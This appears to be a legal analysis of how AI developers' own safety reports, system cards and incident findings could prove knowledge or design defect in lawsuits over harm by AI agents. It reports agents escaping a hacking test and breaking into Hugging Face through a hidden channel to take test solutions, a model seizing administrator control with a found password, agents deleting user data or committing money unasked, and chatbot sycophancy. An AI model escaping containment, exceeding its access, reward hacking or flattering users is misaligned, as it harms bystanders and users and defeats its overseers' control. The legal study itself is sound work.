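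Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide a failure rate by emailing it to a lawyer. A separate rule protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, but routine tests before a release are unlikely to qualify. Material from an investigation after an accident is more likely to qualify, but it may not. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though outside lawyers had arranged for it, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. If a document contains trade secrets, a court will usually restrict who may read it rather than let the developer withhold it.

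Records that one claimant obtains may also become available to later claimants. In the Georgia defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, the Superior Court of Gwinnett County sealed parts of the record in November 2024. A New York University law clinic asked the court to unseal them, and neither party objected. The court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025) found that no one had shown that harm to anyone's privacy clearly outweighed the public interest.

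### How specific must the knowledge be?

*Walters* is also the leading decision so far on whether an AI developer is at fault because it knew that its model makes mistakes. In May 2023, a journalist named Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. The summary falsely said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights organization. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the story was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 the court gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial.

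In the *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters argued that it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was spreading falsehoods, since OpenAI constantly told users that ChatGPT makes things up. He compared the company to a neighborhood gossip who begins each story by saying it may not be true. He also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone on Earth. OpenAI had formally admitted that Altman said this.

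The court rejected Walters's argument that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it would sometimes invent facts. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), the court thought this argument amounted to strict liability. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's objection that, on Walters's theory, a developer could not operate a large language model at all without being liable for every mistake, no matter how careful it had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing such errors.

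The court also held that Walters was a public figure on the relevant subject, so he had to prove "actual malice". That required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements about him were false or likely to be false. OpenAI's general awareness that ChatGPT makes errors did not meet that standard, and the court cited the company's efforts to prevent errors and warn users as evidence against malice. Walters also lost on the separate ground that he had conceded he suffered no actual damage.

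The warnings also mattered because defamation depends on how a reasonable reader would understand a statement. The court held that a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken this one as fact, since OpenAI had warned users repeatedly and Riehl had received a message from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he provided. Walters took no part in that conversation, but the warnings defeated his claim because they affected what Riehl believed. Warnings would not protect a deployer's customer in the same way, because the harm from an agent deleting that customer's records does not depend on what anyone believed.

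*Walters* is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts, and Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the opinion offers only limited insights. Its most transferable point is that knowing a product sometimes fails isn't negligence by itself, since carmakers know that some of their cars will crash. The claimant in the invented case would accept that point but argue that the developer had a safer training recipe, knew how much harm it would prevent, and released the more dangerous agent anyway. This narrower argument would still allow developers to sell coding agents, and the claimant would have evidence of a reasonable alternative, which Walters never supplied.

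How precisely the developer's document describes a behavior therefore also affects whether it proves knowledge. A general caution is close to the disclaimers in *Walters*, while a measured rate of unrequested deletions identifies the kind of harm. OpenAI's explanation of how GPT-5.6 came to delete users' home directories also identifies the mechanism. If the same model later deleted another home directory in the same way, OpenAI could hardly argue that it had known only of errors in general.

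Mukherjee and Chang propose another way to connect a model's behavior with human fault. Courts would examine the model's observable characteristics, treating its goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A system card would supply much of the material, but the proxy for foresight needs caution. Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5 was aware of transgressing during some reckless actions. Those signs are evidence about the model, and to prove what Anthropic knew, a claimant would need to show when its researchers found them.

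### When a small rate meets a large volume

Claimants have a good reply to the argument that a developer knew only of a remote possibility: a small risk per session can make harm nearly certain across many sessions. In the invented case, a rate of 1 in 20,000 sessions meant about 250 destructive actions a month. If one in 50 of those does serious damage, the expected number of serious cases is five a month, and if the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is about 99.3%. The developer can then be nearly certain that there will be a victim, even though it doesn't know who.

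By the same figures, a single deployer that runs 1,000 sessions a month has about a 5% chance of at least one destructive action that month, and about a 0.1% chance of a serious one. A developer's lawyer would use those probabilities to argue that this particular loss was unlikely.

For negligence, the claimant has the better argument. A defendant doesn't need to foresee the particular victim, only a risk of this general kind of harm to people in the victim's position. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that deploy autonomous systems that jurors may treat even unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable. A published rate for the behavior makes it easier for them to do so. But foreseeability does not settle whether the developer was careless, and the court in *Walters* was right to treat these as separate questions.

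A claimant might go further and argue that the developer intended the harm. Tort law treats a result as intended if the defendant knew it was substantially certain to follow, even if the defendant did not want it. Read literally, this rule would make almost every mass manufacturer an intentional wrongdoer, since a product that sells in the millions is sure to hurt someone. A comment to the Restatement (Third) suggests limiting the rule to cases where the defendant knows that harm will come to a particular person or to someone in a small group. With that limit, the rule would not normally cover a developer with customers all over the world, but it might if the developer knew that one deployer had set the agent to clear out live databases every night.

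### Reports from users

Customer complaints can give a developer the specific knowledge that a system card lacks. If ten deployers had told the developer that its agent deleted databases after misreading the same command, an eleventh could offer those reports to show notice, even if it could not prove that each one was accurate. Courts usually require earlier incidents to be reasonably similar to the one in dispute, but they tend to apply that requirement less strictly when the incidents are offered only to show notice. A complaint that the agent wrote bad code would do little to show that the developer knew of its tendency to delete databases.

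Reports also affect the date from which the developer knew. A carmaker that learns of a problem after selling a car no longer controls the car, but a developer that hosts its own model supplies it afresh in every session and can often add a filter or withdraw the model within days. It is therefore reasonable to judge the developer by what it knew on the day of the harmful session, although courts have yet to settle this. If customers have downloaded the model's weights, the developer cannot change those copies when later reports arrive, and may be able to do little except warn.

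### What a company tells its investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must disclose the main risks to its business. Anthropic filed its public registration statement, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages concern risk factors, including the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it could face product liability, negligence and failure-to-warn claims over harm from autonomous agents.

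An earlier version was more useful to a claimant who had lost a database. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes a prospectus in which Anthropic said that agents' autonomy could increase the potential for harm from errors and misalignment. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* cites deleting data and carrying out financial transactions as examples of actions that may be hard to reverse. The first example is close to the facts of the invented case, but it includes no rate.

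These filings are the company's own statements, so they are admissible against it on the same basis as a system card. But they carry less weight as evidence of what the company knew, because lawyers draft risk factors broadly so that investors cannot later complain of a surprise. A long list of possible problems does not show that the company expected any particular one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls S-1 filings in general mostly repetitive boilerplate and thinks Anthropic's plays down the danger.

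A filing is stronger evidence when it describes events that have already happened. Securities law encourages companies to disclose such events, because presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has come true may mislead investors. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held this in a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Almazora reports that Anthropic told investors about the cybersecurity tests in which its models reached real systems. In one test, an early version of a model found a stored password while working on an impossible task, used it to take administrator control of a third party's system, and then changed system settings. A claimant whose system later suffered the same kind of intrusion could use that account to show that Anthropic knew its models could do this, but a claimant whose loss came before the tests would need an older document.

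## How have lawsuits used developers' own safety findings so far?

Plaintiffs have begun to quote OpenAI's own accounts of its models' misbehavior, though not yet in a case much like this report's invented one. The clearest example is *LASST v. OpenAI*, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, filed in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. LASST sued because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold a developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. If CNBC is right, by the end of September 2026 nobody had publicly sued a developer over a database its agent deleted.

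### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, to measure the most they could do. OpenAI had tried to seal the agents off from the internet, but they got out and took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's systems, which was a form of reward hacking. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was a bystander.

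LASST relies heavily on two reports published on August 26. One is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The three say they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and examined events from June 26 to July 13. They had unusually close access, but the period they examined starts a month after the agents first got out.

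Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the timeline LASST alleges. The agents had reached the internet by May 26, and on June 26 they took control of an internal software tool. OpenAI took the tool offline on July 5 and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 10 and 11. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds, from OpenAI's report, that a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.

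According to LASST, about 1,200 agents used a hidden channel to communicate, and about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. The agents were working together, so this was closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 separate decisions, and 58% is not a sound estimate of how often OpenAI's agents attack outsiders.

### Whose knowledge counts?

LASST has to prove knowledge because it sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which applies to someone who knowingly accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

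LASST cites the outside investigators' finding that some agents' reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical" to show what the agents knew. This evidence is vivid, but it concerns the models, as do the internal signs of transgression that Anthropic found in Mythos 5. A court would have to decide whether model-generated text can establish the knowledge the statute requires of a defendant. LASST also relies on a California law that now bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but a plaintiff must still prove every element of its claim.

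The June 27 alert is better evidence of what OpenAI knew, because employees looked into it 13 days before the break-in began. It is weakened by the fact that, as Axios describes it, the alert concerned movement through the network, not an attack on another company. The May 26 escape would help LASST more if OpenAI's staff knew of it at the time. The date alone doesn't prove they did, since a company investigating in August can date events it missed in May.

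LASST's strongest fact may be that on July 7 OpenAI resumed testing agents without the usual filters, even though it had already seen enough to take the tool offline. Willful blindness is still hard to prove. In a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court described it as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Employees who investigated an alert and misjudged it may have been careless, but they didn't deliberately avoid finding out what had happened.

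The same events would fit a negligence claim better. A plaintiff could argue that OpenAI had a specific warning and an obvious precaution, pausing the test until it understood what the agents were doing. A heading in OpenAI's technical report indicates that the company's production guardrails would have detected the intrusion. A plaintiff could cite those guardrails as another precaution that OpenAI had and chose not to use. OpenAI could cite the same heading to argue that its commercial products are safer than the models it was testing.

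In another heading of its report, OpenAI calls reward hacking "a common problem in training and evaluations". Plaintiffs in other cases will probably quote this, but the statement is broad and was written after the intrusion. METR's 2025 figures on reward hacking by o3 are older and more specific. OpenAI would answer that gaming a scoring program is very different from breaking into another company. A court might accept that answer on a claim that requires knowledge of the intrusion itself. It should carry less weight in a negligence case about a hacking test, where breaking into computers is the skill the agents are using. Lotz reports that LASST also objects to OpenAI giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended, which is likely to encourage reward hacking.

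Evidence of an earlier intrusion would be more useful than either document. LASST lists several, including a May attack on RubyGems, a public software registry, but Constantin reports that these incidents came to light after July. They may help LASST argue that the agents will break out again. To prove what OpenAI knew in July, however, LASST would need records showing that the company had discovered the May attack by then. Fifteen attorneys general have sought records of this kind. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, they sent a letter demanding information about any earlier case of an agent breaking into a system it should not have touched.

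### Why the case is a limited test

The computer-access statute lets the owner of an affected computer sue for damages. LASST doesn't own Hugging Face's computers, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff enforce other laws if it has itself lost money or property. That law provides for injunctions and restitution but not damages. LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. The same dispute over the word "knowingly" could arise under that injunction after another incident.

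LASST may also struggle to show that it suffered a loss. It alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the intrusion. In a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, California's supreme court held in 2023 that diverted staff time can be enough to show a loss if the organization spent it responding to a threat to its mission and not on the lawsuit itself. OpenAI will probably argue that briefing people about AI incidents is ordinary work for a group like LASST.

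Hugging Face, which could avoid this problem, is not a party. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called it "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons it had not sued. Hugging Face could sue for its own losses under the computer-access statute and add a negligence claim.

The agents were also models under test that no customer had bought, so LASST's suit doesn't raise the questions of whether a commercial product was defectively designed or whether a system card gave adequate warning. If the case gets that far, a deployer whose database was deleted could learn more from how the court treats alerts, transcripts and incident reports as evidence of what a company knew. OpenAI has called the intrusion a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". News coverage as of early December 2026 shows no later step in the case.

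### The chatbot cases

The cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT are closer to ordinary product liability, but the alleged harm is mostly suicide, violence and delusion. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve of them under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, but two plaintiffs opposed it, including Matthew Raine, who filed the oldest of the twelve after his 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide.

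The lawyers who requested coordination wrote that OpenAI had designed and sold ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". This is nearly the opposite of claiming that OpenAI's tests had revealed the danger. A plaintiff can argue both, because a company may test too little and still ignore what it finds, but the two arguments need different evidence. Test results can prove actual knowledge, while a testing schedule that left no time to find an obvious problem supports constructive knowledge.

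First County Bank is suing OpenAI on behalf of the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. The bank alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a single week, over its safety team's objections. Such objections would show that people inside the company thought the testing was inadequate, but not that anyone had found the model's tendency to support delusions. Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (*Lyons v. OpenAI*). Both cases concern the same conversations, but Soelberg was the user and his mother was a bystander, so arguments about what a user accepted or ignored apply only to him.

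Raine alleges that OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 of his son's messages for self-harm content during the conversations. These flags are much more specific than a test result because they concern the person who died. An alert that no employee reads is weak proof of actual knowledge, but the flags are good evidence that the company could have programmed ChatGPT to end the conversation.

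In its formal answer to Raine in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused the product, that he had thought about suicide long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. OpenAI also pointed to its terms of use, which prohibit minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. These arguments are mostly about causation rather than what OpenAI knew. The point about directing Adam to help could also be used against OpenAI, since a company whose product gives the same warning 100 times has plenty of evidence that the warning isn't working.

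The February order stayed the cases, including challenges to the pleadings, until a trial judge took over. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more suits on October 14 and expected them to join the coordinated proceeding.

### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, under its consumer protection statute and public nuisance law, accusing them of promoting ChatGPT as safe "despite knowing the danger". The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said at a news conference that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). Such warnings would be powerful evidence, but the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites mostly academic studies, newspaper reports and other people's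 lawsuits when it describes ChatGPT's dangers.

Outside sources like these are better proof of constructive knowledge than of actual knowledge, as Florida's argument about young children illustrates. The state cites a federal privacy rule that applies when a company has actual knowledge that children under 13 are using its service. As proof, the state writes, "Given the widespread reporting on this subject, Defendants possess this knowledge." Someone at OpenAI has very likely read the reports, but an internal count of young users would be much better proof.

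Florida has figures for one tendency, sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them whatever they say. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined ChatGPT's conversations with Allan Brooks, whom the chatbot had convinced that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Adler found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These are not rates for ordinary users, because the conversations attracted attention for going so badly. The *Washington Post* examined a much broader set of 47,000 conversations and found that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often "yes" was the right answer.

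A more damaging OpenAI post, from May 2025, explains why the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and trials with users looked good. A plaintiff harmed during the few days that the update was in use could cite this as an internal warning about the tendency that caused the harm. In cases about other versions of the model, the post is more useful as evidence that OpenAI knew from May 2025 that its standard tests could miss sycophancy.

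On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints. Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said suing separately let each state use its own consumer fraud law.

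The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. An internal finding matters in such a case because it contradicts what the company told the public. The states also say that rogue agents may commit computer crimes or act against a user's intentions, and they cite OpenAI's own admissions about Hugging Face. This is the closest any of the state suits comes to using a developer's report on its agents as evidence about a product that people can buy. But to show that OpenAI knowingly misled customers, the states need documents that predate the advertisements. OpenAI may also argue that it can't have hidden a problem it described in a public report. That argument is weaker against parents, who are far more likely to have seen an advertisement than a technical report on a security incident.

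Bird also quoted Altman's remark that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Lawyers like such statements because jurors remember them. But this remark is weak proof of knowledge because, like Altman's comment in *Walters* about not trusting ChatGPT's answers, it doesn't identify a particular danger.

Iowa has added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. In August, fifteen attorneys general led by Iowa's Bird had already written to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The accusation resembles negligence and doesn't depend on knowing how often a model misbehaves, since anyone testing hacking agents should check that they can't get out. Iowa may find it harder to explain how a test inside OpenAI harmed the Iowa consumers its fraud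 statute is meant to protect.

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. This responds to the claims about children but not those about agents. Florida has asked its court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. Before Iowa sued, when its lawyers sought permission to hire outside counsel, the Iowa Attorney General said the likely claims "have not been litigated to judgment in any court".

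### The verdict against Meta

The best available example of a jury hearing about a technology company's research into its own product is *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the California social media case that ended in a verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026. The plaintiff, a young woman identified by her initials, said the companies' apps had addicted her as a child. The jury decided the case on negligence because Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was overseeing California's coordinated social media cases, had dismissed the strict product liability claims in 2023 on the ground that the platforms were not products in the relevant sense.

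That ruling made the companies' knowledge more important. The plaintiff's lawyers questioned Meta's witnesses about internal documents, including a study called Project MYST, which found that parental supervision had little connection with teenagers' compulsive use of social media. The study undercut the argument that parents could deal with the problem themselves. It didn't prove that Instagram had harmed this plaintiff, and Meta blamed her difficulties on her family life. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so nobody can say how much the research contributed to this one.

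Plaintiffs suing AI developers can't fully copy this approach. Meta's research became public largely through leaks and litigation, so lawyers could present it as a secret. A system card is public from the start, and a developer can present it as evidence of candor. But the Meta plaintiffs also had to connect research on teenagers in general with one person's mental health. Connecting a general finding to a specific harm is much easier with a coding agent, because the agent's log can show that it ran the command that deleted a database.

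## Is a tendency acquired in training a design defect?

An agent's log may prove that it deleted a database, but in a product liability claim the deployer must also prove that the agent was defective. Every copy of a model shares its tendencies, so the natural claim is design defect. But the parties will dispute whether a tendency the agent acquired in training is part of its design.

### The choices behind a tendency

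Claimants will argue that training is a series of design decisions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a huge number of practice tasks, and a scoring system rewards some attempts more than others. The developer chooses the tasks and the scoring rules, decides when to stop training and what the agent may do without asking, and picks the release date. If an agent earns a reward for finishing a job and loses nothing for deleting a folder along the way, it may well learn to delete folders. Mukherjee and Chang argue more generally that courts should look past an AI system's operations to the human choices that shaped them.

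OpenAI noticed, for example, that its Codex coding agents were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits that a user had made while the agents were working. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the remedy. During training, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned a reward for leaving them alone. OpenAI also built a test of how well an agent preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Scores rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and the two models released between them scored 0.70 and 0.75.

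OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published seven weeks later, describes the same training for the next model. OpenAI also added a prompt to one of its Codex products so that the agent would ask the user about conflicting edits before continuing. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88. If the score is the share of test cases that an agent completes without damage, the failure rate fell from 24% to 12% in seven weeks.

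This is good evidence that a developer can identify a destructive tendency and train against it. It is weaker evidence of how much the training achieved, because the scores come from different models, which also differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2-Codex received the training and scored only 0.01 higher than its predecessor. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the simulated user. The cards report no such comparison, so a claimant's lawyer should ask for one in discovery.

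OpenAI also credits the later alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra to training choices, ranging from the composition of the data used in the first stage of training to the grading used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol.

Default permissions are the easiest of these choices to call a design, because people write them. By default, Codex agents run in a sandbox without network access and can edit files only in the current project, though users can loosen both limits. If the agent in the invented case could delete a live database by default without asking, the deployer could call that setting the defect and avoid the argument about training.

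### The developer's replies

A developer can reply that nobody specified the behavior, but that doesn't defeat the claim. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* accurately describes a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as "discovered rather than designed". Similarly, a carmaker doesn't specify that a fuel tank should burst in a rear-end collision. But it chooses where to put the tank, and its liability for a design defect depends on whether that choice was acceptable.

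A reward can produce behavior that nobody wanted. In a harmless example from April 2026, a Google engineer noticed that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. *The Goblin Incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced the habit to failures in reinforcement learning, which had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not intend the habit, but it had built the training process that produced it.

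Developers often can't find the cause of a tendency. Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos 5, in the cybersecurity test that reached real systems, tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet. The company calls this biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, and the behavior did not become more common during training, which suggests that the practice tasks were not directly rewarding it. But adding practice tasks meant to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In Anthropic's simulations of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how far these results apply to real situations, but they suggest that a developer can reduce a tendency without knowing its cause. A claimant who offers a safer design as evidence may therefore not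 need to explain the flaw's origin.

A more serious problem for claimants is that a design that does better on one measure can do worse on another. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI added a harder test in which an agent had to undo its own changes after a long job while leaving the user's work intact. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had done so well on the first test, scored 0.08 for preserving the user's work, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A jury that saw only one of the tests would think GPT-5.3-Codex a much safer design or a much less safe one, depending on which test it saw. The scores don't prove that the earlier training caused the setback, but a developer's expert could use them to argue that an alternative design might have prevented one kind of loss and caused another.

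The claimant would answer that OpenAI dealt with the second problem quickly. It trained GPT-5.4 Thinking, released a month after GPT-5.3-Codex, to revert its own changes while protecting the user's. The model scored 0.53 on the harder test and 0.86 on the first. A model that scores 0.53 still loses a lot of work. If nobody had known how to do better, the developer would rely on the state-of-the-art defense.

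### What would an ordinary user expect?

Courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the older one, the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Sharkey notes that the 1998 Restatement (Third) confined this test to manufacturing defects, but some states still apply it to designs. California does so when jurors can rely on everyday experience. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court held that the test did not suit a dispute about how a car's wheel and floor should behave in a particular collision.

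The test works well when an agent ignores an instruction. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that an agent should leave a live database alone when told to. Some overeager actions are nearly as clear. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, recounts a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which few people would expect. People might disagree, though, about whether an agent told to free up disk space should delete an old backup.

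Published rates complicate the test, because the developer in the invented case could argue that its customers expected one destructive action in 20,000 sessions, since the system card listed that rate. That argument is stronger against professional deployers, who may have read the card, than against ordinary consumers, who probably haven't.

Bystanders have a different problem, since they may have no expectations about the product. Ramakrishnan criticizes *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit rejected a claim by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against the maker of the fertilizer allegedly used in the bomb. The court did so because the victims couldn't show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, the customers whose records the agent destroyed could lose their case because the deployer,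 a different company, knew the risk.

### Weighing the safer recipe

Published rates are more useful to a claimant under the risk-utility test. In California, a claimant who proves that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing harm wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, jurors consider how grave and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and disadvantages would have been. The Restatement (Third) instead requires the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Sharkey calls this version especially demanding and says it has not spread widely. Even where the law doesn't require an alternative design, claimants usually offer one because jurors want to know what the company should have done.

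In the invented case, the alternative design is the safer training recipe. Suppose a destructive action causes an average loss of $20,000, so that the 250 actions a month cost $5 million. The recipe would prevent 75% of them and save $3.75 million, but the agent would complete 3% fewer tasks, or 150,000 fewer sessions a month if each session is one task. That is a saving of $25 for each session not completed. The released design therefore fails the test if a completed session is worth less than $25 and passes if it is worth more.

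The break-even value is the rate of destructive actions, times the share of them that the recipe prevents, times the average loss, divided by the share of tasks given up. The number of sessions cancels out, so a higher volume increases the total harm without making the design any worse. Volume matters only if the recipe has a fixed cost. A $6 million retraining cost, spread over a year, would lower the break-even value to about $22.

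The result is very sensitive to the other inputs:

| Change to the example | Monthly saving | Sessions given up | Recipe is justified if a session is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.75 million | 150,000 | $25 |
| Average loss is $8,000 | $1.5 million | 150,000 | $10 |
| Recipe prevents only 40% of the actions | $2 million | 150,000 | $13 |
| Recipe costs only 1% of tasks | $3.75 million | 50,000 | $75 |
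| Every session is a tempting one | $300 million | 150,000 | $2,000 |

The parties would find an average of $8,000 if five of the 250 actions each cost $400,000 and the rest did no damage. The last row uses the 0.4% rate from the tempting sessions, which a deployer might face if it used the agent only to clear out old databases. The safer recipe is almost certainly worth having for that deployer, but it may be a waste for one that uses the agent only to write new code.

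Given that difference, having the agent ask before it deletes data may be a better alternative than retraining it for everyone. This would mostly interrupt sessions where deletion comes up. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow confirmation rules that business customers can set for computer use, so something like this was feasible by March 2026. A claimant would still have to show that the agent would reliably ask.

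The value of a session depends on the customer's loss when the agent fails to finish, not on the session's price, and that loss is hard to estimate. It might be $2 if the customer tries again and the agent succeeds, or $100 if a programmer has to spend an hour on the job. These figures fall on opposite sides of $25, so the case could depend on evidence about what customers do after a failure.

The risk-utility test adds up everyone's gains and losses. Losses to the deployer's customers should therefore count in full, even though the extra completed sessions mostly benefit the deployer and the developer. Ramakrishnan warns that courts don't always do this, because product liability developed to protect consumers, and judges' thinking about consumer expectations can influence how they apply the test.

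### Who has the numbers?

No single party has all the inputs. If the developer hosts the agent, its monitoring is the best source for the rate of destructive actions. Only the developer is likely to know how many of those actions the recipe prevents and how many tasks go unfinished because of it, since measuring either means training and testing another version of the model. The deployers, their customers and their insurers know the losses, and the deployers know best what a finished session saves them.

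If no one has measured the effect of a safer design, the lack of evidence hurts whichever side has the burden of proof. In California, the burden falls mostly on the developer once the claimant has shown that the design caused the harm. Where the claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design, a developer that never trained a safer version has no measurements to hand over, so the claimant's expert has to estimate the effect from outside the company.

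A claimant may be able to avoid this problem if the developer already sold a safer model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after finding that it went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. Someone harmed by GPT-5.6 could offer GPT-5.5 as the alternative design, because it was a working product and OpenAI had measured the difference. OpenAI would reply that the older model is a less capable product, much as a small van is not an alternative design for a truck. It would also cite its finding that absolute rates of the behavior remained low. The jury would then need figures for both the extra harm and the extra capability.

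Ramakrishnan objects that a question about design can distract jurors when the real complaint is about the developer's conduct. If a developer tested too little and released a model with a hidden tendency, jurors asked about "an alternative design" are indirectly deciding how much testing it should have done. In a negligence claim, they would decide that directly. The objection is weaker in the invented case, where the developer had found the tendency and had a safer way to train the model. A documented tendency should therefore be easier to treat as a design defect than one nobody had noticed.

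### Is the published specification the design?

Some developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A claimant could argue that this document is the model's intended design, and that an agent that violates it has a manufacturing defect because it departs from that design, as a cracked bottle does. The court would then not have to weigh risks against benefits. The developer's own tests might provide the proof. Anthropic, for example, tested how well Claude Mythos Preview adhered to its constitution.

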